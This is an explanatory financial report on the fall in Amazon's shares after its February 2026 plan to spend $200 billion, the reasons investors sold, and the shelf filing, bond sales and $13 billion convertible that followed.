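Amazon's shares fell 5.55%, from $222.69 at the close on February 5, just before the company announced its plan, to $210.32 at the close on February 6, the first full trading day afterward. Many reports put the fall at 9% or 10%, but those figures come from trading on the evening of the announcement or early the next day, before the shares recovered part of the loss.

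The closing figure understates the reaction, because the US stock market rose by about 2% on February 6. The fall was also part of an 18% decline over nine trading days, and nearly half of that decline came before Amazon released its results.

### From the announcement to the next day's close

Regular trading in US shares ends at 4 p.m. Eastern time, but investors can keep trading through electronic networks until 8 p.m. Most large companies publish their results soon after 4 p.m., so after-hours prices are the first to reflect the news.

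CNBC's *Amazon stock falls 8% on $200 billion spending forecast, earnings miss* and Reuters gave the lowest and highest estimates of Amazon's fall on the evening of February 5. FXEmpire quoted a price between the two, and Kim's *Amazon Stock Falls Sharply on Earnings* gave the largest drop up to the time of writing. The next day's prices come from the market summary *Market Updates*, Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026), StockStory (2026) and The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, Feb. 6* (2026). Prices marked "about" are calculated from the reported percentage.

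| Time | Price | Change from $222.69 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 5, evening | about $205 | −8% | CNBC |
| February 5, evening | $202.38 | −9.1% | FXEmpire |
| February 5, evening | about $200 | −10% (largest so far) | Kim |
| February 5, evening | about $197 | −11.5% | Reuters |
| February 6, during trading | about $203 | −9% (largest so far) | *Market Updates* |
| February 6, 11 a.m. | $205.02 | −7.9% | *Stock Market Update* |
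| February 6, afternoon | about $207 | −7.2% | StockStory |
| February 6, close | $210.32 | −5.55% | The Motley Fool |

All of these figures can be right, since each describes a different moment. Only the last one is the day's loss.

StockStory also gave a closing price of $209.79, which is wrong. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* for the following Monday listed Amazon at $208.72, down $1.60, so Friday's close was $210.32. StockStory's figure may be from shortly before the close.

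Closing prices show a fall of nearly 10% if two days are counted instead of one. The shares lost 9.7% from the February 4 close of $232.99 to the February 6 close. *Stock Market Today, Feb. 5* (2026) reports that Amazon fell 4.42% in regular trading on February 5. But that fall came before the release, so the two-day figure does not measure the reaction to it.

### Why after-hours prices can overshoot

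Far fewer people trade in the evening. During the day, many buyers have orders waiting at prices just below the last trade, so even a large sale moves the price only a little. After hours, there are fewer orders and wider gaps between their prices, so a sale of the same size can push the price down much further.

The first sellers on February 5 also knew less, because the release covered the $200 billion in one sentence and Jassy had not yet taken questions about it. Large funds often wait for the call and analysts' notes before they trade. By the end of the next day, investors had traded 178.4 million Amazon shares, about four times the daily average of the previous three months, so that day's closing price reflects many more people's judgment than any price from the evening before.

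Thin trading can push a price too far in either direction, though, so it doesn't fully explain why every evening figure was worse than the closing loss. Part of the reason is how reporters choose their numbers. A fall of "as much as" 10% is the largest drop up to the time of writing, and it stays in the headline even if the shares recover ten minutes later.

### The loss in market value

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Amazon had 10,734,920,870 shares on January 28, according to its annual report. The loss on February 6 was therefore:

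$12.37 × 10.735 billion shares = about $133 billion

That drop cut Amazon's market value from $2.39 trillion to $2.26 trillion, a loss of about $130 billion. At the lowest after-hours price in the table, the loss would have been about $275 billion.

Some automatically generated news pages give figures that don't fit any of the above. *Amazon Plunges 9.07%, Wipes Out $180 Billion in Largest Single-Day Value Loss* describes the fall on February 6, but the two figures in its title can't both be right, because 9.07% of Amazon's market value was about $217 billion. The page also attributes the fall partly to AWS growth slowing to the mid-teens, but AWS had just reported its fastest growth in 13 quarters. The fall was also not a record in percentage terms, as Bloomberg described it as the biggest since August.

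The $133 billion is the fall in the price of the last trade multiplied by Amazon's total number of shares, not money that investors took out of the company. Investors did not sell the great majority of those shares that day. The 178.4 million traded were equal to 1.7% of the total, and some probably changed hands more than once.

### The market rose on the same day

The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, rose 1.97% on February 6, from 6,798.40 to 6,932.30. The Motley Fool's note has a slightly lower preliminary figure, but the Monday figures in WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/9/2026* (2026) confirm the close of 6,932.30, since the index gained 32.52 points that day to reach 6,964.82.

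Amazon therefore trailed the index by about 7.5 percentage points. This is a better measure of the reaction to the announcement than 5.55%, because without any news Amazon would probably have risen along with other shares. A rise of 1.97% would have taken it to $227.08. It closed $16.76 below that, a difference of about $180 billion across all its shares. (That this matches the figure on the automatically generated page is a coincidence.)

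The calculation assumes that Amazon would have moved exactly in line with the index, which is only a rough guess. If its shares normally moved 1.3% for every 1% move in the market, they should have gained about 2.6%, and the gap would be 8.1 percentage points. Amazon is also one of the largest companies in the S&P 500, so its own fall held the index down. If its weight was 4%, the other companies must have risen by about 2.3% on average.

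Briefing.com's *After Hours Report* (2026) put the technology sector's gain higher still, at 4.1%, as it rebounded from heavy selling earlier in the week. Amazon had been part of that selling, so it might have been expected to rebound too, but it trailed the sector by nearly 10 points. The sector is a poor yardstick, though, because chipmakers led much of the rebound, and Amazon's plan to spend $200 billion, a large part of it on chips and servers, may have helped their shares. The S&P 500 has the same problem to a smaller degree, so 7.5 points is a reasonable but inexact estimate.

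The market's rise explains only part of Amazon's recovery during the day. At 11 a.m. the S&P 500 was up 1.2% and Amazon was down 7.9%. From then until the close, the index gained another 0.8%, while Amazon gained 2.6%. Some investors evidently thought the morning price was too low.

### Nine falls in a row

Amazon's shares began falling three days before the first regular trading session after the announcement. They closed at $242.96 on February 2, according to the price record *Amazon (AMZN) in 2026*, and then fell in every session through February 13.

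| Sessions | Closing price | Fall | Market value lost | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 3 to 5 (before the announcement) | $242.96 to $222.69 | 8.3% | $218 billion | 46% |
| February 6 | $222.69 to $210.32 | 5.6% | $133 billion | 28% |
| February 9 to 13 | $210.32 to $198.79 | 5.5% | $124 billion | 26% |
| All nine sessions | $242.96 to $198.79 | 18.2% | $474 billion | 100% |

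The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, Feb. 17* (2026) put the total loss in market value at nearly $450 billion. Using the share count in the annual report gives a somewhat higher figure. It is misleading to attribute the whole loss to the $200 billion plan, because nearly half of it came before Amazon published that figure.

The table divides the loss by date, though, which doesn't fully separate its causes. Alphabet had announced its spending plan on the evening of February 4, and investors could guess that Amazon's would be large too. Some of the 4.42% fall on February 5 may have happened because they expected to dislike Amazon's figure. Most of it probably wasn't specific to Amazon. Microsoft, which had reported its results the week before, was down 5% half an hour before that day's close, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). The S&P 500 lost 1.2%.

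The falls after February 6 were mostly small. Amazon lost 0.76% on Monday, February 9, when the market rose, and 0.84% on Tuesday, according to *Stock Market Today, Feb. 10* (2026). It lost about 1.4% on Wednesday. The shares fell most on Thursday, by 2.20% to $199.60. finanzen.ch's *Stock Market Today, Feb. 12* (2026) linked that fall partly to analysts cutting their price targets. The shares fell another 0.41% on Friday.

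The S&P 500 fell 1.4% that week, so a general market decline would explain roughly a quarter of Amazon's 5.5% loss. From the close before the announcement to February 13, Amazon fell 10.7% while the index rose 0.6%. The gap widened from 7.5 percentage points on the first day to more than 11.

By then the shares were within $2 of the lowest price reported on the evening of the announcement. Another week of news had affected the price since that evening, so the similar price doesn't show that the people who sold then, in response to one release, were right.

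IG (2026) reported that the nine falls were Amazon's longest losing run since July 2006. *Amazon Stock Snapped Its Worst Losing Streak Since 2006* (Palumbo) gave the same month, citing Dow Jones Market Data. The length of a run is a weak measure of how badly a share has done, because a fall of 0.41% counts as much as one of 5.55%. A rise of a few cents on February 9 would have broken the run but left investors hardly any better off.

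A losing run always starts after a day on which the shares didn't fall. Amazon's began after a 1.5% rise on February 2, so the loss measured from that day's close is larger than the 16.9% loss measured from the end of January. IG also reported a 23% fall from a high of $258.60 in early November, three months before the announcement.

The losing streak ended on Tuesday, February 17, after a public holiday on Monday. Amazon gained 1.19% to close at $201.15, while the S&P 500 rose 0.1%, according to Stock News' *U.S. Markets Close Higher as Amazon Halts Nine-Day Losing Streak*. The gain recovered about $25 billion, or 5% of the value lost over the nine sessions. The shares rose about another 2% the next day, to $204.79.

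Amazon's shares ended February at $210.00, down 12.2% for the month and 32 cents below their close on February 6. They had recovered nearly all of the following week's losses, but none of the loss from the first day after the announcement.

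## Why did investors sell?

The $200 billion plan was probably the main reason Amazon's shares fell on February 6. Investors doubted that the spending would pay off soon enough. AWS was growing more slowly than its main rivals, which mattered mostly because it made the spending look riskier. A weak forecast of first-quarter profit gave investors another reason to sell, but the two-cent earnings miss hardly mattered. A general fall in technology shares explains about half of Amazon's loss in the days before the announcement, but none of the loss on the day after it.

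### Technology shares were already falling

Technology shares were falling that week because investors worried that the largest companies were spending too much on AI and that AI would take customers from software companies. The second worry followed Anthropic's release of free tools for automating tasks such as legal work, according to *Dow soars by 1,200 points to top 50,000 for the first time* (Choe, 2026). The chipmaker AMD fell 17.3% on February 4, according to *S&P rings up 5th loss in 6 days* (Choe and Lichtenberg, 2026). The next day, an index of software and services companies fell 4.6%, its seventh loss in a row, according to *Wall Street ends sharply down as AI worries weigh* (CommBank, 2026).

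The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, lost 3.9% between the end of January and the close on February 5 (calculated from the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/6/2026* (2026)). Amazon lost about 6.9% over the same period, so the wider decline could account for a little over half of its fall.

A market-wide decline can't explain the fall in Amazon's shares on February 6, when the Nasdaq rose 2.2%. The chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom gained 7.8% and 7.1% that day. Choe attributed those gains to hopes for continued AI spending and gave Amazon's plan as an example. The plan therefore seems to have lifted the shares of companies that sell AI equipment while hurting Amazon's own, which fits the view that capital spending was the main cause of the fall. But chip shares were also recovering from steep losses, so they might have risen that day anyway.

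### The profit forecast and the earnings miss

Amazon's forecast of first-quarter operating income was clearly bad news. The midpoint of its range, $19.0 billion, was $3.2 billion (14%) below the $22.2 billion consensus reported in Bloomberg's *Amazon falls after vow to spend $200b on AI this year* (2026).

Investors had some reason to expect first-quarter operating income above the midpoint of Amazon's forecast. Fourth-quarter operating income had been $1.5 billion above the midpoint, or $3.9 billion without special charges. If Amazon beat its first-quarter midpoint by as much, operating income would be between $20.5 billion and $22.9 billion, much closer to what analysts expected.

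Bloomberg linked the low forecast to the spending plan, but the unexpected part of the plan would have had little effect on first-quarter profit. Amazon planned to spend about $50 billion more in 2026 than analysts had expected, or $12.5 billion a quarter. If the first quarter's $12.5 billion all went on equipment that lasts five years and entered service, on average, halfway through the quarter, the extra depreciation would be about $0.3 billion, a tenth of the shortfall. Most of the rest probably came from other costs, such as the additional $1 billion for Amazon Leo and lower prices in stores abroad. Once all $50 billion of equipment was in use, though, it would add $10 billion a year to depreciation.

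The earnings miss is a much weaker explanation. Earnings per share were only 1% below the consensus, a difference Quartz described as normally "within the noise". Revenue and AWS growth both beat expectations. Morningstar's *Amazon Earnings* reported no areas of concern with demand and kept its fair value estimate at $260 per share.

### Slower growth than Azure and Google Cloud

AWS revenue grew 24% in the fourth quarter, faster than analysts expected, which on its own should have raised Amazon's shares. But Google Cloud grew 48%, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), and Microsoft (2026) reported 39% growth for Azure, its cloud computing business. Investors already knew both figures when Amazon published its own. The comparison could still make them doubt the plan, because Amazon was proposing to spend more than either rival while its cloud business grew more slowly.

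Jassy replied on the February call that growing 24% from such a large base is harder than growing faster from a small one, CRN reported. AWS had a run rate of about $142 billion, and its quarterly revenue rose $6.8 billion from a year earlier. Google Cloud, with a run rate of just over $70 billion, added about $5.7 billion. Microsoft's release doesn't give Azure's revenue in dollars, but the segment that contains Azure added $7.4 billion, probably mostly from Azure. These figures support Jassy's argument in the comparison with Google Cloud, but Azure may have added as much revenue as AWS from a smaller base.

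Over the year, AWS's lead over Google Cloud in quarterly revenue grew in dollars, from about $17 billion to about $18 billion, but shrank in relative terms, from 2.4 times Google Cloud's revenue to 2.0 times.

The two companies' backlogs (sales under contract but not yet delivered) were much closer. AWS had $244 billion, up 22% from the previous quarter, while Google Cloud had $240 billion, up 55%. This supports the view that Google was catching up. AWS has since sped up too, growing 39.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Digital Commerce 360.

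### The gap in free cash flow

In 2025 Amazon's operations brought in $139.5 billion. If they brought in the same amount in 2026, and Amazon spent $200 billion, the gap would be:

$200 billion − $139.5 billion = $60.5 billion

Operating cash flow was growing, however. It rose 20% in 2025, and another 20% would take it to $167.4 billion:

$200 billion − $167.4 billion = $32.6 billion

Morgan Stanley analysts reportedly forecast negative free cash flow of about $17 billion for 2026, and Bank of America analysts forecast about $28 billion. If both assumed exactly $200 billion of cash capital spending, they expected operating cash flow to grow faster than in 2025.

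| Growth in operating cash flow | Operating cash flow in 2026 | Free cash flow in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $139.5 billion | −$60.5 billion |
| 20%, as in 2025 | $167.4 billion | −$32.6 billion |
| 23% (implied by Bank of America's forecast) | $172 billion | −$28 billion |
| 31% (implied by Morgan Stanley's forecast) | $183 billion | −$17 billion |
| 43% | $200 billion | $0 |

Free cash flow matters to shareholders because a company can use it to repay debt, buy back shares or build up savings. When it is negative, the company has to draw on its savings, borrow or sell new shares. Amazon held $90.1 billion in cash at the end of 2025. The largest gap in the table would have used up two-thirds of that without threatening Amazon's ability to pay its bills in 2026, but Jassy had declined to set any limit on later spending.

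Investors also worried that Amazon might take on new debt or issue new shares, which would reduce existing holders' stakes, according to *Amazon Delivers on AWS, but $200 bln Cap-Ex Plan Clouds the Outlook*. Amazon's February 6 filing, which let it sell debt or shares, may have added to those worries, but it can't have started the selling because the shares had already fallen about 10% the evening before.

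### How investors treated Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet's shares are a useful comparison because the company had announced its own plan one day earlier. LSEG's average forecast for Alphabet's 2026 capital spending had been $115.3 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026).

| | Amazon | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Planned 2026 capex | $200 billion | $180 billion (midpoint) |
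| Amount above the LSEG consensus | 38% | 56% |
| Operating cash flow in 2025 | $139.5 billion | $164.7 billion |
| Planned capex minus 2025 operating cash flow | $60.5 billion | $15.3 billion |
| Cloud revenue growth, latest quarter | 24% | 48% |
| Change in share price, next trading day | −5.55% | −0.55% |
| Change in the S&P 500, same day | +1.97% | −1.23% |

Investors probably judged each company's plan by how much of it the company could pay for from its operations and by how fast its cloud business was growing, and Amazon looked worse than Alphabet on both. Unexpectedly high capex alone would not explain the selling, because Alphabet's plan exceeded analysts' forecasts by more than Amazon's did, yet Alphabet's shares barely fell and did better than the index.

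Meta's shares fit this explanation too. Meta also announced more capex than investors expected, but its shares held up better than those of its peers. *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (Buchbinder, 2026), a note from the brokerage LPL Financial, gives free cash flow as a likely reason. Meta's trailing twelve-month figure had risen from the previous quarter, while those of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and the software company Oracle had fallen.

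Three companies are too few to establish why investors sold. Alphabet also reported a 30% rise in quarterly net income and rapidly growing use of its Gemini AI models, which may have protected its shares regardless of its cash flow.

### Why one day's price cannot divide the loss

Amazon published the spending plan, the profit forecast and the quarter's results in the same release. Investors responded to all three at once, so the fall in the share price doesn't show how much each contributed.

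The profit forecast alone could explain anywhere from almost none of the fall to more than all of it, depending on how long investors expected the $3.2 billion shortfall to last. A single shortfall would justify a loss of about $3 billion in market value, or 2% of the $133 billion that Amazon lost on February 6. If investors expected the same shortfall every quarter, it would come to $12.8 billion a year, or 16% of Amazon's 2025 operating income. A 16% fall in the share price would have been nearly three times the actual one.

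Analysts' later forecasts suggest an answer between those extremes. By February 25, analysts had cut their forecast of Amazon's 2026 operating profit by 2.4%. A proportional fall in the shares would be about a third of the 7.5 percentage points by which Amazon trailed the S&P 500 on February 6. But the cut doesn't isolate the effect of the first-quarter forecast, because it also includes depreciation that analysts added for the larger spending plan.

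The causes also interacted. An investor might have accepted $200 billion of capital spending from a company whose cloud revenue was growing 48%, or 24% growth from one that was spending $150 billion. Such an investor objected to the combination of high spending and slower growth, so there is no correct way to divide the loss between the two.

### The case against the spending

Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told Bloomberg that the shares fell because capital spending was increasing by more than AWS revenue. He said investors were worried "that investments are growing faster than returns". They also feared that the three big cloud companies were caught in "an escalating build-out" that might not pay off for every one of them.

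On Luria's first point, Amazon planned to increase its capital spending by about $72 billion in 2026, while AWS's revenue would rise by about $31 billion if it kept growing at 24%. This large gap doesn't mean the investment would lose money, because much of the new capacity would earn revenue only in later years. Waiting is less likely to resolve Luria's second point, since a shortage of computing could end just as all three companies finish building.

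Luria cut his rating from buy to neutral and his price target (the price an analyst expects the shares to reach, usually within a year) from $300 to $175. He thought AWS was losing its lead and "scrambling to catch up through escalating investment", according to Newsquawk's *Sell-side on Amazon (AMZN)*. He also worried about Amazon's stores, because shoppers might start using chatbots such as Gemini and ChatGPT to find products, so the lower target reflects more than the capex plan. The new target was 17% below the February 6 closing price, which is unusually pessimistic for a neutral rating.

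Strategists at the investment bank Evercore ISI focused on free cash flow (FCF). They wrote that 2026 was "likely a negative FCF year for Amazon", as Edwards reported in *Big Tech approaches 'red flag' moment* (2026). Expected FCF for the big AI spenders as a group had dropped below its 2022 low, which Evercore called a "yellow flag". A negative total for the group would be a "red flag". Evercore still considered the companies' debt levels healthy and expected the S&P 500 to end the year about 13% above its mid-February level.

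Other investors were also becoming less tolerant of capex. In Bank of America's February survey of fund managers, 35% wanted companies to improve their cash position instead of increasing capex, up from 26%. The survey wasn't specifically about Amazon, but it helps explain why investors reacted badly to a plan that required patience. Reuters' *Amazon shares slide as $200 billion outlay fans fears over AI returns* (2026) described comparisons with the dot-com boom, when many of the companies that paid to build much of the modern internet earned only modest returns.

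### The analysts who still recommended the shares

Unlike Luria, most analysts continued to recommend the shares, though they lowered their price targets slightly. The changes in the table come from Newsquawk, *Amazon Files For Mixed Shelf Offering To Support Future Capital Needs* (Kumaresan, 2026), *Amazon Stock Enters 'Prove It Mode'* and Parameter's *Amazon (AMZN) Stock*. "Overweight" roughly means "buy".

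| Firm | Rating | Old target | New target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Overweight | $315 | $300 | −5% |
| KeyBanc | Overweight | $308 | $285 | −7% |
| Goldman Sachs | Buy | $300 | $280 | −7% |
| Bank of America | Buy | $286 | $275 | −4% |
| Rosenblatt | Buy | $305 | $296 | −3% |
| Cantor Fitzgerald | Overweight | $260 | $250 | −4% |
| D.A. Davidson | Neutral (was buy) | $300 | $175 | −42% |

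The six firms that kept their positive ratings cut their price targets by about 5% on average, close to the day's fall in the shares. Their lowest new target, $250, was 19% above the February 6 close. These targets are only modest evidence that the shares were cheap, because brokerage analysts recommend buying far more often than selling.

Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley based his recommendation on strong growth at AWS, greater efficiency in the stores business and Amazon's consistent return on invested capital. He called the company an "under-appreciated GenAI winner". Buchbinder, however, saw signs that returns on invested capital were eroding among the big AI spenders, while noting that they had also declined in 2023, before profits caught up.

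KeyBanc's Justin Patterson accepted that the spending would reduce free cash flow and earnings per share, but expected the effect to be temporary because Amazon was building ahead of AI demand. Bank of America's Justin Post cut his price target because of volatile profit margins and lower valuations across the sector. Analysts at the research firm MoffettNathanson told Reuters that Amazon wouldn't spend $200 billion without good signs of demand, but that "the margin of error is shrinking".

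Morgan Stanley and Bank of America both recommended the shares while forecasting negative free cash flow for 2026, and Evercore agreed with them about the direction of Amazon's cash flow that year. Analysts disagreed about how much the new capacity would earn afterward, and no result that Amazon had published by February could settle that. Devitt, an analyst at Wedbush, wrote that Amazon had entered "prove it mode" and that investors would probably want "more tangible returns" before they were comfortable with the spending.

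## What did the filing on debt and equity allow, and what has Amazon raised?

The filing of February 6, 2026 let Amazon sell bonds, shares and other securities to the public at short notice. It set no amount and did not commit Amazon to selling anything. It replaced a very similar filing that had just expired after three years, so Amazon would probably have made it regardless of its spending plans. But investors who expected heavy borrowing were right. By early December, Amazon had sold about $107 billion of bonds in 2026 and agreed to a $17.5 billion bank loan.

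### Permission to sell

A company that wants to sell securities to the American public normally has to register them first with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A shelf registration lets the company do most of that work in advance. It files a general prospectus describing the kinds of securities it might sell. When it wants to sell some, it adds a supplement with the amount, the interest rate and the other terms.

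Kumaresan reported on the morning of the filing that it covered debt, equity and hybrid securities, which combine features of the two, and did not specify the size of any offering. The missing amount is little evidence of Amazon's intentions, because large, established companies can register an unspecified amount and pay the regulator's fee only when they sell. Kumaresan's headline called the filing a "mixed shelf offering", a phrase that is common in market news but confusing, because Amazon was not yet offering anything.

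The equity part of the filing posed the greatest risk to existing shareholders, but even a large sale of new shares would have diluted their stakes only modestly. At the February 6 closing price, Amazon could have covered the largest cash shortfall calculated earlier for 2026, $60.5 billion, by selling about 288 million shares, or 2.7% of its shares outstanding.

### Why Amazon filed in February

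US rules let a company use a shelf registration for three years. Amazon's *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2025), for a bond sale that November, relied on a general prospectus dated February 3, 2023. Amazon filed the new shelf three years and three days after that date.

The old prospectus also had sections on debt securities, common stock and "other securities". The right to sell shares was therefore not new, and Amazon had not added it to pay for the $200 billion plan.

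The three-day gap was probably harmless. Companies usually avoid selling securities just before they publish results, when they know things that buyers don't, and Amazon published its results on February 5. Amazon could have waited longer to renew its shelf registration if it had no plans to borrow, so the filing is weak evidence that it wanted to keep that option, and the bonds it sold the following month are much stronger evidence.

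### The bond sales

Amazon began borrowing heavily before it filed the new shelf registration. In November 2025 it sold $15 billion of bonds, its first US dollar bonds in three years, according to Particle's *Amazon Sells $15 Billion in First U.S. Dollar Bonds in Three Years*. The table starts with that sale.

| Date | Amount sold | Value in US dollars | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $15 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
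| March 2026 | $37 billion | $37 billion | $52 billion |
| March 2026 | €14.5 billion | about $16.4 billion | $68.4 billion |
| June 2026 | C$14 billion | about $10 billion | $78.4 billion |
| July 2026 | $25 billion | $25 billion | $103.4 billion |
| September 2026 | £4.25 billion | $5.8 billion | $109.2 billion |
| December 2026 | $13 billion (convertible) | $13 billion | $122.2 billion |

Amazon (2026) reported raising $53.4 billion from long-term debt in the first quarter. Subtracting the $37 billion from the dollar sale leaves $16.4 billion for the euro sale.

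Davis Polk's *Amazon.com €14.5 billion notes offering*, from a law firm that advised the banks selling the bonds, lists eight sets of euro bonds. They mature between 2028 and 2064, and the fixed interest rates run from 2.8% to 4.85%. These rates are lower than Amazon pays in dollars, but the euro bonds aren't necessarily cheaper, because interest rates differ between currencies and Amazon will need more dollars to repay the bonds if the euro rises.

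*Amazon takes on $17.5B in new debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the June sale was a record for the Canadian market. Days later, Amazon agreed to the $17.5 billion loan, which Citigroup led. In September it sold bonds in sterling for the first time, according to *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale* (Sunil, 2026).

Selling bonds in several currencies gives Amazon access to investors who buy few dollar bonds. This also helps because many bond funds limit how much they lend to any one company, and a company that sells bonds every few months can reach its regular buyers' limits.

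### What investors charged

The three dollar sales included bonds with similar maturities, so their interest rates are easy to compare. The rates in the next table come from Davis Polk's *Amazon.com $15 billion notes offering*, *Amazon.com $37 billion notes offering* and *Amazon.com $25 billion notes offering*.

| Approximate length | November 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 | Rise, in percentage points |
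|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.90% | 4.00% | 4.60% | 0.70 |
| 5 years | 4.10% | 4.25% | 4.80% | 0.70 |
| 7 years | 4.35% | 4.55% | 5.10% | 0.75 |
| 10 years | 4.65% | 4.875% | 5.30% | 0.65 |
| 30 years | 5.45% | 5.80% | 6.10% | 0.65 |
| 40 years | 5.55% | 5.95% | 6.25% | 0.70 |

Amazon's borrowing costs rose by about 0.7 percentage points in eight months, or $175 million a year on a $25 billion sale. A bond's yield is the US government's yield for the same term plus a spread, the extra that investors want for lending to a company. Either could have risen, so the increase alone doesn't show whether investors had become more worried about Amazon. In November the spread on the 40-year bonds was about 0.85 points, down from the 1.15 points the banks first proposed, so investors were then competing to lend to Amazon.

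The fall in demand relative to the amount sold is a clearer sign of change. Orders for the November sale peaked near $80 billion, more than five times the amount sold. 金融界's *亚马逊拟发行130亿美元可转债，为互联网泡沫以来首次* (2026) put orders at 3.2 times the amount sold in March and 2.5 times in July. That article, from a Chinese financial site, was generated by AI from other companies' data, so its figures need some caution.

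These ratios are imperfect. Investors often order more than they want and drop out when the banks lower the interest rate, so a peak ratio looks better than a final one. Bigger sales also tend to have lower ratios. In March, orders were 3.2 times the $37 billion sale, or about $118 billion, well above the November peak. But July's orders were about $63 billion, just over half of March's, even though Amazon offered higher interest rates.

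Bank of America's verdict on the July sale points the same way. The bank reportedly called it the worst performance by a new bond from a big cloud company since Meta sold $30 billion in October 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*, had reported that Amazon was seeking at least $25 billion. It ended up selling exactly that. (The same article called the sale Amazon's biggest of the year, but the March dollar sale was almost half as large again.)

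According to 金融界, Amazon told its bankers in July that it did not plan to borrow again in 2026. It then sold the sterling bonds and the convertible, which together raised about $18.8 billion. Amazon most likely changed its mind because it increased its capital spending plan by $20 billion later in July.

### How much Amazon owes

At the end of 2025, Amazon had $68.8 billion of long-term debt to repay. Its long-term debt had reached $173 billion by September 30, 2026, up from $51 billion a year earlier, according to 金融界. The December convertible would raise it to about $186 billion.

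The known bond sales support the September figure. Amazon sold about $109 billion of bonds between November and September, which would raise its debt from $51 billion to $160 billion. The other $13 billion probably came from the Citigroup loan, with repayments of older debt offsetting the rest of the loan.

Amazon had about $54 billion more cash than debt at the end of 2025. Nine months later, its debt exceeded its cash by about $67 billion, a change of $121 billion. It still held about $106 billion in cash, against $173 billion of debt. These figures appear to count as cash the bonds and other securities that Amazon could sell quickly.

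Press reports also give much larger totals. In June, Stanciuc put Amazon's total debt at over $225 billion, up 50% in a year. That implies about $150 billion a year earlier, roughly three times its long-term debt at the time, so the figure must include other obligations, most likely leases on data centers and warehouses.

Amazon's total payment commitments were even larger, at $883 billion as of September 30, up 36% from three months earlier. 中财网's *亚马逊拓展融资工具 设立最高800亿美元硬件担保融资安排* (2026) reported that the total includes debt and interest, leases that have not started, and orders for property and equipment. Most of it is for things Amazon will receive over many years rather than money it has borrowed, and future revenue can pay part of it. But a company with large commitments can't cut its spending as quickly when demand weakens.

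### Can Amazon afford the debt?

If Amazon paid 5% a year on all $173 billion, the interest would be about $8.7 billion, or 11% of its 2025 operating income. The actual interest is probably lower because Amazon sold some of the older bonds at lower rates, and the euro bonds also pay less. Amazon's profits would have to fall very far before it had trouble paying the interest.

Amazon doesn't have to repay much soon, either. Counting the new dollar and euro bonds and the debt it had at the end of 2025, it must repay about $12 billion in 2028 and $11 billion in 2029. The convertible raises the total for 2030 to about $20 billion. If the Canadian bonds, the sterling bonds and the Citigroup loan also all came due in 2030, Amazon would have to repay about $53 billion that year, or 38% of its 2025 operating cash flow.

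But Amazon has to repay long-dated debt from earnings that nobody can forecast well. About two-thirds of the dollar bonds it sold in March and July mature in 2033 or later, and $3 billion of them mature in 2076. Servers bought in 2026 will probably be worn out by 2033, before Amazon has repaid these bonds. That is a problem unless the servers have already earned back their cost and Amazon has kept the money or reinvested it well.

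### How the convertible bond works

On December 1, Amazon priced $13 billion of convertible bonds, which holders can exchange at a set price for shares or their value in cash. Investors accept a lower interest rate on these bonds because they gain if Amazon's shares do well and still get the original loan back if the shares do badly, provided Amazon can pay.

Amazon had last sold convertible debt during the dot-com boom, when it raised $1.25 billion in January 1999 and €690 million in February 2000. It was losing money then, and a low interest rate mattered more to it than it does now.

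Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026) gives the terms. The bonds pay 0.75% a year and mature on January 15, 2030. Each $1,000 of bonds corresponds to 2.9306 shares, which makes the conversion price $341.23 a share. That is 30% above the December 1 closing price of $262.48. The whole sale corresponds to:

13 million bonds of $1,000 × 2.9306 shares = about 38.1 million shares

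That is 0.35% of the 10.73 billion shares Amazon had in January. Until December 16, the banks that first bought the bonds can buy another $2 billion of them, which would raise the total to about 44 million shares, or 0.41%.

Amazon will not issue nearly that many shares. When holders convert, it must pay the original $13 billion in cash and can choose to use shares only for any value above that, according to *Amazon closes a $13 billion convertible, due 2030* (Second Order by TKN, 2026).

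If the share price is $400 when the bonds mature, the 38.1 million shares will be worth about $15.2 billion. Amazon would pay $13 billion in cash and owe another $2.2 billion, which it could cover by issuing 5.6 million shares.

Amazon has also bought protection against that second payment, using contracts called capped calls. Under these, a bank pays Amazon if Amazon's share price rises above about the conversion price. The payment stops growing once the shares reach $524.96, twice the December 1 price. The next table assumes that the contracts cover the same 38.1 million shares.

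| Share price at maturity | Owed above the $13 billion | Paid by the capped calls | Left for Amazon | New shares, if it pays in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| $400 | $2.2 billion | $2.2 billion | $0 | 0 |
| $524.96 | $7.0 billion | $7.0 billion | $0 | 0 |
| $700 | $13.7 billion | $7.0 billion | $6.7 billion | 9.5 million |

Shareholders are therefore diluted only if the share price more than doubles in about three years, which would take growth of 25% a year. Even at $700 a share, the new shares would be less than 0.1% of the total.

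### Was the convertible cheap?

The 0.75% interest rate makes the convertible look much cheaper than it is. Amazon pays $97.5 million a year in interest, compared with $598 million at the 4.6% rate it paid on its three-year bonds in July. The lower rate saves Amazon about $500 million a year in interest, or $1.56 billion by the time the convertible matures.

But Amazon pays $1.385 billion upfront for the capped calls. It expected to receive $12.96 billion after the banks' discount and expenses, which leaves about $11.6 billion to spend. (Newsroom America's article shows that Amazon pays for the capped calls out of the $12.96 billion, although its subtitle describes that amount as what remains after paying for them.) Receiving $11.6 billion, paying 0.75% interest on $13 billion and repaying $13 billion in January 2030 is equivalent to borrowing at about 4.6% a year.

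That is almost exactly the rate on the July bonds. It applies at any share price up to $524.96, because the capped calls cover the rest of what Amazon owes. Above that price, the cost rises. Interest rates may have changed between July and December, so Amazon may have paid slightly more or less than it would have on ordinary bonds sold the same day. The low rate on the convertible debt mostly reflects the value of the right to convert, and Amazon spent much of what it received for that right on the capped calls.

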